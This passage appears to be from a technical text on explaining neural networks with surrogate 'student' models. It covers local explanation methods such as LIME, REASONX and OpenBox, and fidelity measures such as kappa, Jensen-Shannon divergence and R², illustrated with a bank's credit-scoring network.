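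One test for hidden information is to shuffle the detector's scores among cases with the same human label for the concept. A grey-legged bird then gets the score of another grey-legged bird, which preserves the named concept but breaks any link with the background. If fidelity drops sharply, the student was relying on something other than the label. That could be harmless, such as how grey the legs are. Editing the suspected cause in some images, for example by replacing the water with grass, and rerunning both the detector and the network can help to check this.

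## Explaining a single prediction

An applicant the bank turns down will usually want to know what counted against them, rather than how the network treats applicants in general. Mimic learning can explain the decision in two ways: by examining how the global student reaches its prediction for that applicant's values, or by fitting a local student to the network's outputs for inputs close to the applicant's.

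### Reading the global student at one case

The first step is to run both models on the case and compare their outputs. Suppose the bank's tree rates anyone with two or more missed payments as high risk, and an applicant has missed three. If the network rates this applicant as medium risk, the path through the tree explains a rating the network did not give. The bank should discard the path and try a local student instead.

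If the models agree, the explanation is the list of tests on the applicant's path through the tree or, for an additive student, the height of each curve at the applicant's values. Agreement on one case doesn't prove that the network relied on the same features, but running both models on altered copies of the case can test this. For example, if changing three missed payments to one lowers the tree's rating, it should lower the network's rating too.

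A path can also include tests that made no difference. Suppose a tree tests whether the applicant is over 30, then whether their income is below 25,000, and rates everyone below that income as high risk. Age matters only for people who earn more. The path for a 40-year-old with an income of 20,000 still includes the age test, although income alone determines the rating. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) mentions a stricter kind of explanation, the sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of the applicant's feature values that determines the tree's prediction whatever the other values are.

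### Finding what would change the outcome

REASONX is a program that answers questions about a decision tree, including a tree trained as a student. It treats each path as a set of inequalities, adds any conditions the user states, and searches for values that satisfy them all. It produces factual rules, which describe the path the case follows, and contrastive rules, which give conditions under which the tree would predict a different class. The user can require, for example, that birthplace stays the same and age does not fall, or ask for the smallest change that would lead to a different class.

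State and colleagues demonstrated this on census data, using models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Their teacher was a boosted ensemble of trees, not a deep network, but the method needs only the teacher's outputs. A three-level student tree agreed with the ensemble on 92.1% of held-out cases. For one person whom both models placed above $50,000, the factual rule was a capital gain above 7,073.5 and an education level of at most 12.5 on a coded scale. The education condition helps locate the person's leaf in the student tree, and doesn't mean that having less education raised the prediction.

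By default, REASONX returns no factual rule for a case if the tree and the teacher disagree about it. Users can also set a minimum rate of agreement between the two in the relevant leaf. With a minimum of 95%, the three-level tree supplied rules for only 70% of the test cases. A five-level tree supplied them for 76%, but its rules had four conditions on average instead of three. The three-level tree's rules had a precision of 97.9%, compared with 93.0% for Anchors, a method that searches for a separate rule around each case. This comparison favours REASONX, because Anchors returned a rule for every case, including the ones that REASONX left out.

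A contrastive rule can have lower fidelity than the leaf it comes from, so it should be checked separately. Suppose the network agrees with the tree on 950 of the 1,000 applicants in a leaf. If a contrastive rule applies only to the 60 who are under 25, and 30 of the 50 disagreements are among them, the rule's fidelity is 50%, compared with 95% for the whole leaf. REASONX estimates a rule's fidelity by drawing 10,000 random points that satisfy it and running the teacher on them. For the person in the example, the contrastive rule required a capital gain of at most 4,243.5, along with limits on other features, and its estimated fidelity was 99.8%. REASONX draws the points evenly and ignores correlations between features, so fidelity for real people may differ.

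When an explanation names one specific change that would have altered the prediction, a single run of the teacher network is enough to check it. Before telling an applicant that one fewer missed payment would have changed the decision, the bank should run the teacher on the same application with that one change.

### Fitting a student around one case

A small tree fitted to every applicant may match the teacher poorly near a particular one. State and colleagues also fitted three-level trees to artificial neighbours of single cases. On German credit data, fidelity was 95.2% for these local trees and 76.7% for the global tree, and the local trees did better on four of the five datasets. They have an easier task, since each has to match the teacher only near one case.

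However, a tree can have high local fidelity and explain nothing. This happens when the teacher puts every neighbour in the same class, because a tree with no tests then matches it perfectly. On the German data, REASONX found a contrastive rule from the local tree for only 65% of cases. State and colleagues attribute such failures to neighbourhoods that are too narrow to reach the other class.

The best-known local method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), usually avoids this problem by fitting the teacher's probabilities instead of its top class. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. For a case x, it chooses the student g that minimises

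$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - z\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here f is the teacher, each z is an altered copy of the case, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features the student uses. The weight π falls as z gets further from x, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly it falls. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, set out the procedure, which amounts to four steps:

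1. Make many copies of the case with randomly altered features.
2. Run the teacher on each copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

### How the neighbourhood changes the answer

Suppose a teacher has one input and the output f(x) = x², and someone wants to explain its output at x = 0.8. Samples at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 have outputs of 0.36, 0.64 and 1.00, and the line that fits them best has a slope of 1.6, which is also the exact slope of the curve at 0.8. If the samples are instead spread evenly from −1 to 1, the curve's fall on the left cancels its rise on the right, so the best-fitting line has a slope of 0. That line wrongly suggests that x has no effect on the output.

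A line fitted to y = x² using samples spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a slope of 1, but the curve's slope at 0.8, the case being explained, is 1.6. For this curve, the line's slope is always twice the midpoint of evenly spread samples, so it is wrong whenever they are not centred on the case. Widening the samples evenly around 0.8 keeps the slope at 1.6 but makes the line fit worse. With samples at −0.2, 0.8 and 1.8, the line predicts 1.31 at 0.8, about twice the true output of 0.64. For most other curves, widening the neighbourhood also changes the slope.

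LIME samples from the whole feature space and relies on the weights to keep the fit local, as Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) point out in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*. In the x² example, a sample at 0 gets a weight of about one ten-millionth when the width is 0.2, but even a sample at −1 gets a weight of 0.44 when the width is 2. LIME's default width is ¾√n for n features, or 2.7 for 13 features. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, a typical case is about √n away from the average case, so this width covers much of the data. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the default is not truly local.

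A very narrow neighbourhood gives most of LIME's samples almost no weight, so the fit depends on only a few of them. The explanation may also be too local to be useful, since the effect of earning 10 more a year may be a poor guide to the effect of earning 5,000 more. It is best to choose a width that suits the question, then refit with half and double that width. If a main feature's coefficient changes sign or the feature drops out, the explanation should state the range it applies to.

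### Realistic neighbours for images

For images, LIME usually creates neighbours by hiding patches, which produces pictures unlike any the network saw in training. *DeepVID* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2019), a visual tool for explaining and diagnosing image classifiers, uses more realistic neighbours. It generates them with a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The autoencoder is trained so that similar codes produce similar images.

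To explain why a network recognised a handwritten 4, for example, one could proceed as follows:

1. Encode the image.
2. Change the code slightly, many times over, and decode each version. The results are other plausible digits, perhaps with a longer stem or a narrower gap at the top.
3. Run the teacher on these images and record its soft labels.
4. Train a small linear model on the pixels to reproduce the soft labels.

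Even if the teacher classifies every neighbour as a 4, the probability of a 9 in its soft labels can rise as the gap at the top narrows. A person can view the student's pixel weights for each class as an image, as with Frosst and Hinton's soft trees. Here, the weights for "9" might be positive across the gap, meaning that ink there makes a 9 more likely.

But realistic neighbours preserve the correlations between pixels, so the student can split an effect among the pixels of a stroke in many ways, as with the two temperature curves in the bike-rental data. The picture is therefore better evidence about strokes than about single pixels. The student also learns nothing about changes that the autoencoder doesn't produce. A decoded image is rarely a perfect copy, so one should check that the teacher gives similar outputs for the original and its reconstruction.

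Wang and colleagues' evaluation included case studies with deep-learning experts. This suits a tool for diagnosing networks, but it provides little evidence about whether people without that training could interpret the weights correctly.

### Local students that can bend

Instead of shrinking the neighbourhood until a straight line fits, one can use a more flexible student. Shrestha and colleagues' method, HF-LIME, builds its student from hinge functions, which are zero on one side of a threshold and rise in a straight line on the other. For example, the bank's income curve, which falls until 30,000 and then stays flat, needs only one hinge:

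−0.2 + 0.09 × max(0, 30 − income in thousands)

HF-LIME also changes the sampling. It picks a random direction from the case and then a random distance, with probabilities that follow the kernel, so it doesn't waste samples on distant points. An earlier method, LEMON, samples the same way but fits a linear student, so comparing all three methods separates the effect of the sampling from that of the hinges. The table shows their errors (RMSE) in matching the probabilities of a neural network with three hidden layers, trained on wine data with 13 features.

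| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

In the narrowest neighbourhood, better sampling was enough and the hinges added nothing, but they helped at larger widths, where the network's output bends more. A student that always output 50% could never have an error above 0.5. LIME's error was barely below that limit at its default width and far above it at a width of 4. Across five datasets and three types of teacher, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's on average, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's.

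HF-LIME's summary of each feature is less convincing because it adds up the coefficients of all the hinges that involve the feature, whether or not they are active for the case. For an applicant with an income of 40,000, the hinge above is zero and small changes in income don't affect the student's output, but the summary would still give income a contribution of 0.09. Reading the hinges themselves avoids this problem.

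Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used a tree with blended splits. Their method, NDT-LIME, fits an ordinary tree to the neighbours, converts it into an equivalent small neural network, replaces the hard thresholds with smooth ones, and adjusts all the splits together by gradient descent. The teacher in each test was a neural network with four hidden layers. Fidelity in the table is the R² between student and teacher on altered copies of the case. Stability is how similar the explanations are across repeated runs on the same case, where 1 means the features' relative weights are identical.

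| Data | Fidelity: linear | Fidelity: tree | Fidelity: blended tree | Stability: linear | Stability: blended tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Iris flowers | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
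| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |

The blended tree matched the teacher best on seven of the eight datasets, but on the Ames data the linear student was clearly better. On wine and digits, even the best student missed more than 40% of the variation in the teacher's output. Blended trees, like soft trees, are harder to read than ordinary trees. It makes sense to start with a linear student, then try an ordinary tree or hinges, and use a blended tree only if the simpler students match the teacher poorly.

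### Exact formulas without a student

For some networks, a local explanation requires no fitting. If every hidden unit replaces negative sums with zero, each unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the network's logits are a linear function of the input. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, a method that calculates this function.

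Take a network with inputs a and b and two hidden units:

- h₁ = max(0, 2a − 3b + 1)
- h₂ = max(0, b − a)
- logit = 1.5h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5

At a = 1 and b = 0, the first unit is on, with a value of 3, and the second is off. Replacing h₁ with its sum and h₂ with zero gives

logit = 1.5(2a − 3b + 1) + 0.5 = 3a − 4.5b + 2

which is 5 at this input, exactly the network's own output. If a stays at 1, the formula holds until b reaches 1. Beyond that point, the first unit is off and the second is on, so the formula becomes 2a − 2b + 0.5.

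The same substitution works through any number of layers. For a network with two hidden layers and weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, the logits are

$$z(x) = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1\,x + c$$

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off, and c collects the constants. The coefficients are the slopes of the logits with respect to the inputs, which standard neural-network software can calculate directly.

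Chu and colleagues compared these formulas with LIME on 600 test images from each of two clothing tasks. The formulas always reproduced the network's predictions. LIME's predictions differed from the network's in telling ankle boots from bags, and differed greatly in telling coats from pullovers. Some were below 0 or above 1, although they were meant to approximate probabilities. The formulas were also more consistent between similar images. About half the images had the same formula as their nearest neighbour, because the same units were on for both.

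The networks in these tests had only ten hidden units, which allow at most 1,024 on-off patterns. The 8,000 training images for boots and bags used just 78 of them. A network with thousands of units can have far more patterns, and a unit may switch after a tiny change to the input. The formula is then still exact for the case itself, but it may not predict what would happen if the applicant earned 5,000 more. A local student fitted over that range could predict this better, although it is only approximate.

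The exact formula can also be long. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, it has 784 coefficients per class, and Chu and colleagues found the ones for coats and pullovers cluttered. Training the network so that most of its weights were zero and none were negative made the coefficients clearer and hardly changed its accuracy, but that produces a different network to explain. The method also requires access to the network's weights, and it doesn't apply to networks with smooth activation functions.

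### Testing whether an explanation is stable

LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction because it samples points at random. In the x² example, samples at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 give a slope of 1.51, and samples at 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 give 1.69. With many features, this variation can change which feature appears most important, or whether a weak one seems to raise or lower the output.

To test for this, one can fit the local student 20 times with new random samples and list the coefficients from every run. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos summarise such runs by averaging the cosine similarity between every pair of explanations. Cosine similarity compares the relative sizes of the coefficients, and the average can be high even when the explanations differ in important ways. Suppose one run gives missed payments a coefficient of 0.6 and income 0.5, and another gives 0.5 and 0.6. The cosine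 similarity is 0.98, yet the most important feature has changed. Coefficients of 1.6 and 0.2 in one run and 1.6 and −0.2 in another have a similarity of 0.97, although the second feature has changed direction. It therefore helps to count how often each feature ranks first and how often its coefficient changes sign.

If the runs disagree, the first remedy is to draw more samples. If that doesn't work, it may help to use a simpler student or to combine features that the student cannot separate, such as two measures of income. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that the lower stability of their blended trees could increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That could help a researcher who compares many runs, but not an applicant who receives only one explanation.

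A second test compares the explanation with those of the most similar real cases. Two nearly identical applicants should usually get similar explanations, unless the network treats them differently. Running the network on cases between the two can show whether it treats them differently.

The stability of an explanation is not evidence that it matches the network. The linear students for California house prices had a stability of 0.999, but their R² with the network was only 0.297. Likewise, a linear fit to x² on samples spread evenly from −1 to 1 has a slope of 0 every time, even though x² varies over that range.

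## How model-level and instance-level explanations differ

An auditor examining the bank's network might ask whether missed payments raise risk scores across the applicant pool. That question calls for a model-level explanation, and so do the questions of a developer looking for faults. A refused applicant, or the loan officer who reviews the appeal, wants to know what led to that one refusal, which calls for an instance-level explanation. An explanation that is correct for the applicant pool can be wrong for one applicant, even when the student matches the network well.

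For a model-level explanation, such as the auditor's, the student has to match the network over the whole pool, including any small groups the audit covers. For an instance-level explanation, such as the applicant's, it has to match at one application and at the altered versions of it that the explanation mentions.

Model-level and instance-level explanations also differ in what evidence refutes them. Suppose the student's curve shows that a second missed payment adds 1.1 to the logit on average. A fresh sample with an average of 0.4 refutes this, but one applicant for whom it adds nothing does not. A single counterexample does refute a stricter model-level claim, such as that the network never responds to postcode. At the instance level, if the bank tells an applicant that a second missed payment led to the refusal, but the application still fails without that missed payment, the explanation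 is false, whatever the average effect for other applicants.

### The same function at both levels

Suppose a teacher computes f = 2a + ab, where a and b are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output averages 2.5 when a is 1 and 0 when a is 0, so the best additive student has a weight of 2.5 on a. The output averages 1.5 when b is 1 and 1 when b is 0, so the weight on b is 0.5. With a constant added to match the teacher's overall average, the student is 2.5a + 0.5b − 0.25.

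| a | b | Teacher | Student | What b adds in the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.75 | 1 |

The student is off by 0.25 on every input, so its mean squared error is 0.0625. The teacher's output has a variance of 1.6875, and the student explains about 96% of it (1 − 0.0625/1.6875). In the student, b adds 0.5, which is right on average but wrong for every input, because b adds either 0 or 1 in the teacher. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, use the term "phantom populations" for a similar problem, where a model fitted to several groups at once describes an average case that belongs to none of them.

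More queries would not help, because this student already fits all four possible inputs as well as an additive model can. High fidelity is not a safeguard either, because the student 2.5a, which ignores b, would still explain about 93% of the variance. The 96% figure therefore mostly reflects how well the student captures the effect of a.

An instance-level explanation can correctly describe the effect of b on a single input. When a and b are both 1, changing b to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 2. But someone who saw only this case might conclude that b always adds 1, which is false for half the inputs.

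### Building up from single cases

Averaging is the simplest way to combine instance-level explanations, but effects in opposite directions cancel out. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that includes the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Raising x₁ by 1 raises the output by 3 in half the cases and lowers it by 3 in the other half. The average effect is zero, although x₁ matters in every case.

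Averaging the absolute values of the effects avoids this, but the result no longer shows the direction of an effect or when it occurs. It also depends on how the local method treats joint effects. Shapley values split the effect of 3x₁x₂ equally between the two features, while a method called PredDiff credits each feature with all of it, so the average for x₁ is twice as large with PredDiff.

Local scores can mislead even before anyone averages them. A Shapley value measures how much learning a feature's value changes the expected output, averaged over every order in which the features' values could be learned. Take 2a + ab at a = 0 and b = 1, where b has no effect. Learning b first raises the expected output from 1.25 to 1.5. If a is learned first, the output must be 0, so learning b changes nothing. The Shapley value of b is the average of 0.25 and 0, or 0.125. Amoukou and Brunel (2026),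 in *Regional Explanations*, prove that Shapley values can credit irrelevant features like this when a function consists of linear pieces, even if the features are independent and the calculation is exact. They found the same fault in LIME.

Reporting how much the effects vary, as well as their average, is helpful. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes a method that changes each input at several points and records the mean and standard deviation of the effects. A large standard deviation is a sign of interactions or a curved relationship. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses a similar measure to detect interactions. For b, the average effect and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the average may describe few cases well.

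Another approach is to show a small set of representative cases. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a larger set is more complete but harder to understand. One method they discuss picks "prototypes", which together resemble the data as closely as possible, and "criticisms", which differ from it as much as possible. Any such set can miss a region of the inputs. If the network treats 2% of applicants differently, a random sample of 20 has a 67% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 100 still has a 13% chance. Picking typical and unusual applicants doesn't solve this, because the network may treat an ordinary-looking applicant unusually.

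Local rules can also be merged into more general ones, as Gajcin and colleagues did for language models that judge prompts. Merging can remove the conditions that made the rules true. For example, the rules "b adds 1 when a is 1" and "b adds nothing when a is 0" can't be accurately merged into a rule that mentions only b. Merged rules can also conflict. One rule might link two missed payments to high risk, and another might link an income above 60,000 to low risk, each accurate near the applicant it came from. If an applicant meets both conditions, someone has to run the network to find out which rule should take priority.

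Even perfect local explanations can more easily show that a feature matters to the whole model than that it doesn't. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) study the smallest set of features that determines a classifier's output for every input. They prove that this set contains exactly the features that can flip the output for at least one input when changed alone. A single input can therefore show that a feature such as postcode belongs in the set, but showing that it doesn't belong requires ruling out such a flip for every possible input.

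### Regional students

A regional student divides the inputs into regions and fits a simple model to each. For 2a + ab, splitting on a is enough. The output is 0 when a is 0, and 2 + b when a is 1. Both formulas are exact, and b has the same effect on every case within a region.

*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms that use a tree to divide the data into regions and fit a linear model in each. SLIM tries every possible split, while GUIDE, MOB and CTree first use statistical tests to choose which feature to split on. The models being distilled were regression models and boosted trees trained on simulated data with three or four features, so the task was easier than explaining a deep network.

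In one simulation, four regions were enough to describe the function exactly. With boosted trees as the teacher, SLIM and GUIDE produced four regions in every run, while MOB and CTree tended to split on an unhelpful feature and needed many more regions.

Another function, x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, was harder to divide into regions because the effect of x₂ changes gradually with x₃. A single linear model can explain only 85% of its variance. With boosted trees as the teacher, SLIM reached an R² of 0.963 with about two regions and 0.991 with about 14, but 14 linear models are a lot to read. The number of regions was also unstable, ranging from 2 to 14 over 100 runs with the middle of three settings for when to stop splitting. For such gradual interactions, Herbinger and colleagues recommend also trying an additive model with pairwise terms.

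*GLEAMS* (2024) bases the number of regions on fidelity. It keeps splitting a region until a linear model fits the teacher's outputs there with an R² above a chosen threshold, or until too few sample points remain. The threshold is therefore the minimum fit in every region except those where splitting stopped for lack of points.

Amoukou and Brunel group cases by which features matter instead of by their input values. They compare a predictor that uses all the features with others that each leave one out, and group cases together if the same omissions make their predictions worse. Each case then gets its group's average importance scores. However, cases in one group can have very different inputs, so the group may have no short description.

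Regions matter most when feature effects vary widely. *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations* (2025) found that, in simulation models, approximations built with global information were less accurate within a region than those built with information from that region. It suggests piecing together regional approximations in such cases.

### Reporting disagreements between levels

For work that uses both local and global students, Yao and colleagues recommend defining the neighbourhood of each local explanation and reporting coverage, the share of test cases with an acceptable local fit. They also recommend reporting where the two levels disagree and marking the regions where the global student is unreliable.

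Suppose the bank fits a local student for each of 1,000 test applicants and requires an R² of at least 0.9. If 940 students meet this standard, coverage is 94%, and the bank should not use the other 60 explanations. Suppose also that the global curve shows risk falling as income rises, but 30 of the local students show it rising. If 25 of those 30 applicants are self-employed, the bank should vary income in those applications and run the network on them. If the network's risk score rises with income, the bank should mark self-employed applicants as a group for whom the global income curve is wrong.

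A single student can also provide both model-level and instance-level explanations. *AID* (2021) describes one for hospitals that use a disease-prediction network on another company's server. For each disease, the student selects a short list of relevant medical codes, which is the same for all patients. For each patient, it weights the codes by their influence on the predictions. These weights are the same for all diseases, so they don't show which disease a code affects.

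To save queries, AID trains a classifier to predict where the student and the network disagree, and sends the network mainly those cases. A hospital could also use this classifier to flag patients whose explanations are doubtful, without sending their records to the server.

### Which questions are easier to answer

Whether an exact answer is easier to compute for one case than for all inputs depends on the type of model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues studied questions about single cases, and Bassan and colleagues added versions that cover all inputs. Each cell in the table gives the result for one case first, then for all inputs. "Easy" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. "Hard" means that no known method stays fast on every model, and "harder" means that the problem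 would probably remain difficult even with a fast solver for NP problems.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set of features determine the output? | easy / easy | easy / hard | hard / hard |
| What is the smallest set that does? | hard / easy | easy / hard | harder / hard |
| Does changing this one feature flip the output? | easy / easy | easy / easy | easy / hard |
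| With these features fixed, how often does the output stay the same? | easy / easy | hard / hard | hard / hard |

Barceló and colleagues also studied how few features would have to change to reverse a decision, which is what a refused applicant is most likely to ask. This number is easy to compute for trees and linear models but hard for networks. A readable student therefore makes an answer quick to find, but that answer still needs checking on the network.

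Linear models are easier to explain for a single input than for all inputs, because for a single input one can rank the features by their effects, as in any additive model without interactions. Across all inputs, the features' contributions vary, so one has to check whether any combination of the features left out of the explanation could change the prediction.

Trees and networks show the opposite pattern when the task is to find the smallest set of features that guarantees the output. Suppose a classifier gives "high" only when a and b are both 1. When both are 0, either feature alone guarantees "low", so there are two smallest sets. The number of candidate sets for one input can grow exponentially with the number of features. Bassan and colleagues prove that only one set is sufficient for all inputs and has no feature that can be removed, which in this example is a and b together. A program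 can find this set by testing the features one at a time.

These results concern exact guarantees, yes-or-no features and the worst case. They matter less for small students. For example, a tree with 15 tests uses at most 15 features, so a computer can try all 32,768 subsets of them. Barceló and colleagues also don't claim that questions that are easy for a computer are easy for a person.

A set of features that exactly preserves the output for every input is often of little use, because it has to include every feature that ever matters. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) therefore requires only that fixing the chosen features preserves the output with a high enough average probability, such as 95%. On a fixed dataset, it is then easy to find a set that cannot shrink any further, even when the model is a neural network. The method starts with all the features and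 drops them one at a time as long as the average stays high enough. This works because fixing an extra feature never lowers the average.

When explaining a single case, fixing another feature can lower the share of inputs that get the same answer. The example classifier gives "low" when a is 1 and b is 0. With neither feature fixed, 75% of inputs get "low", but with only a fixed at 1, 50% do. Dropping features one at a time can therefore stop too early, and the problem remains hard for single cases.

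The choice of student can also affect how hard it is to explain a single decision. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found that the smallest set of features that determines one decision is easy to find in an additive model if each feature has only a few possible values. With continuous features, the set is still easy to find if the model's curves are splines, but hard if they are neural networks.

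### Choosing a level for the task

A developer looking for faults should start with a model-level explanation, because they don't yet know which cases to examine. If the effects vary widely around their averages, a regional student can show where. The developer can then confirm a suspected fault by altering individual cases and running the network on them.

An auditor comparing groups needs a model-level or regional student with a fidelity score for each group. To test a claim that the network never uses a feature, the auditor should look for individual cases where changing that feature changes the output, because the effects can average to zero across cases.

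An applicant needs an instance-level explanation that the bank has checked on the network itself. The loan officer reviewing the appeal needs both this and the regional explanation for similar applicants. If missed payments raised this applicant's score far more than they do for others in the same region, the officer has a specific reason to re-examine the case.

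## Measuring how closely the student follows the network

Suppose the bank has a second network that flags 50 of 1,000 applications as possible fraud. A student that flags none of them agrees with the network on 95% of the applications but doesn't explain why the network flagged the other 50. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a trivial student like this one for comparison.

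### Agreement, F1 and kappa

When the teacher f outputs a class, the simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of n test inputs on which the student g picks the same class:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{f(x_i) = g(x_i)\}$$

Suppose another student flags 50 applications, including 20 of the 50 that the network flags. It flags 30 that the network doesn't and misses 30 that the network does, so the two agree on 94% of applications. That is one percentage point below the student that flags nothing, although this student has clearly learned part of what the network responds to.

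F1 shows the difference when the network's classes take the place of the true ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of applications that both models flag, FP the number that only the student flags, and FN the number that only the network flags. The second student scores 40/(40 + 30 + 30) = 0.4, and the first scores 0. The ranking depends on the class chosen. For the unflagged applications, the first student has an F1 of 0.974 and the second 0.968, which ranks them in the wrong order again. F1 is useful when calculated for the rarer class, or for whichever class the explanation is about.

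Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Aₑ is how often the two models would agree if each flagged applications at its own rate but independently of the other. For the second student, this is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905.

| Student | Agreement | Expected by chance | F1 for flags | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
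| Flags 50 at random (average) | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0.05 | 0 |
| Flags 50, of which 20 match | 94% | 90.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Trivial matches also occur in research. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict which law students would pass the bar exam. When they kept only the features that carried no information about race, every model gave all students the same prediction, so the explanations matched the models perfectly but were worthless. Kappa is undefined here because its numerator and denominator are both zero.

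A harder baseline is the best single test, such as "two or more missed payments". If a tree with 15 tests agrees with the network no more often than that one test does, the other 14 add nothing to its fidelity.

### Scores and probabilities

Agreement ignores how sure the models are. If the network gives an applicant an 88% chance of being low risk and the student gives 52%, they agree on the class, but the student makes a clear decision look like a close one. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the full soft labels, p for the network and q for the student, through their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

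$$JSD = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{m_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{m_c}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and at most 0.69. With two classes, it is 0.081 for this applicant, and would have been 0.001 if the student had given 85%. The related Kullback-Leibler divergence compares p with q directly, and becomes infinite if a tree's leaf gives zero probability to a class whose probability under the network is above zero. One baseline is the divergence of a student that gives every case the network's average probabilities.

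For logits and other numerical outputs, the usual measures are RMSE and R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f(x_i) - g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i) - \bar{f})^2}$$

R² has a built-in baseline, because a student that always predicts the network's average output, f̄, scores 0. But R² also depends on how much the network's output varies. Suppose the student's RMSE is 0.5 everywhere. Across all applicants, where the network's scores have a standard deviation of 2, R² is 0.94. In a group where the standard deviation is only 0.6, R² is 0.31. The RMSE should therefore appear next to R².

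| Teacher's output | Suitable measure | Trivial student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Class, all about equally common | Agreement | Share of the most common class |
| Class, one of them rare | F1 for the rare class, kappa | Near 0 |
| Class probabilities | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Divergence from the average soft label |
| Logit or other number | RMSE and R² | Standard deviation of the output; 0 |

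### Why accuracy is a poor substitute

The accuracies of two models set a minimum and a maximum for how often they can disagree, but the range between them is often wide. If the network is wrong on 5% of cases and the student on 7%, they disagree on at least 2% and at most 12%. Agreement of 90% would then be close to the lowest possible, which is 88%. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes a score that rescales disagreement so that the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1. For the 10% disagreement in this example, the score would be (10 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.8.

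*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* tested how performance relates to fidelity in small language models from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3 families, which learned from larger models of the same families. It measured agreement as the share of the student's final answers that matched the teacher's. On six sets of maths problems, the rank correlation between student performance and agreement ranged from −0.63 to −0.09 and was statistically significant on only two. On eight sets of common-sense questions, it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21 and was never significant. The overlap between the student's and the teacher's written reasoning did not predict performance any better, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.01 on the maths problems.

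"Performance" here probably means the gain from distillation, because the same measure falls as the students get larger. If so, students that gained more did not match their teachers more closely. This means that improved accuracy after mimic learning is not evidence of fidelity. Even when a student's answers match its teacher's, that is not evidence that their reasoning matches. None of these students was a readable model, so the study doesn't show how closely a tree or an additive model would match its teacher.

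### Held-out cases, groups and borderline decisions

To keep the final test separate, Balagopalan and colleagues used 50% of each dataset to train the network, 30% to fit the student, 10% to tune it and 10% to test both. Calculating fidelity on the query set as well helps explain a poor test result. If the student matches the network well on the query set but badly on the test set, more queries or a simpler student may help. If it matches badly on both, it is too simple or the fitting method has failed, as it did with the image networks of Stanton and colleagues.

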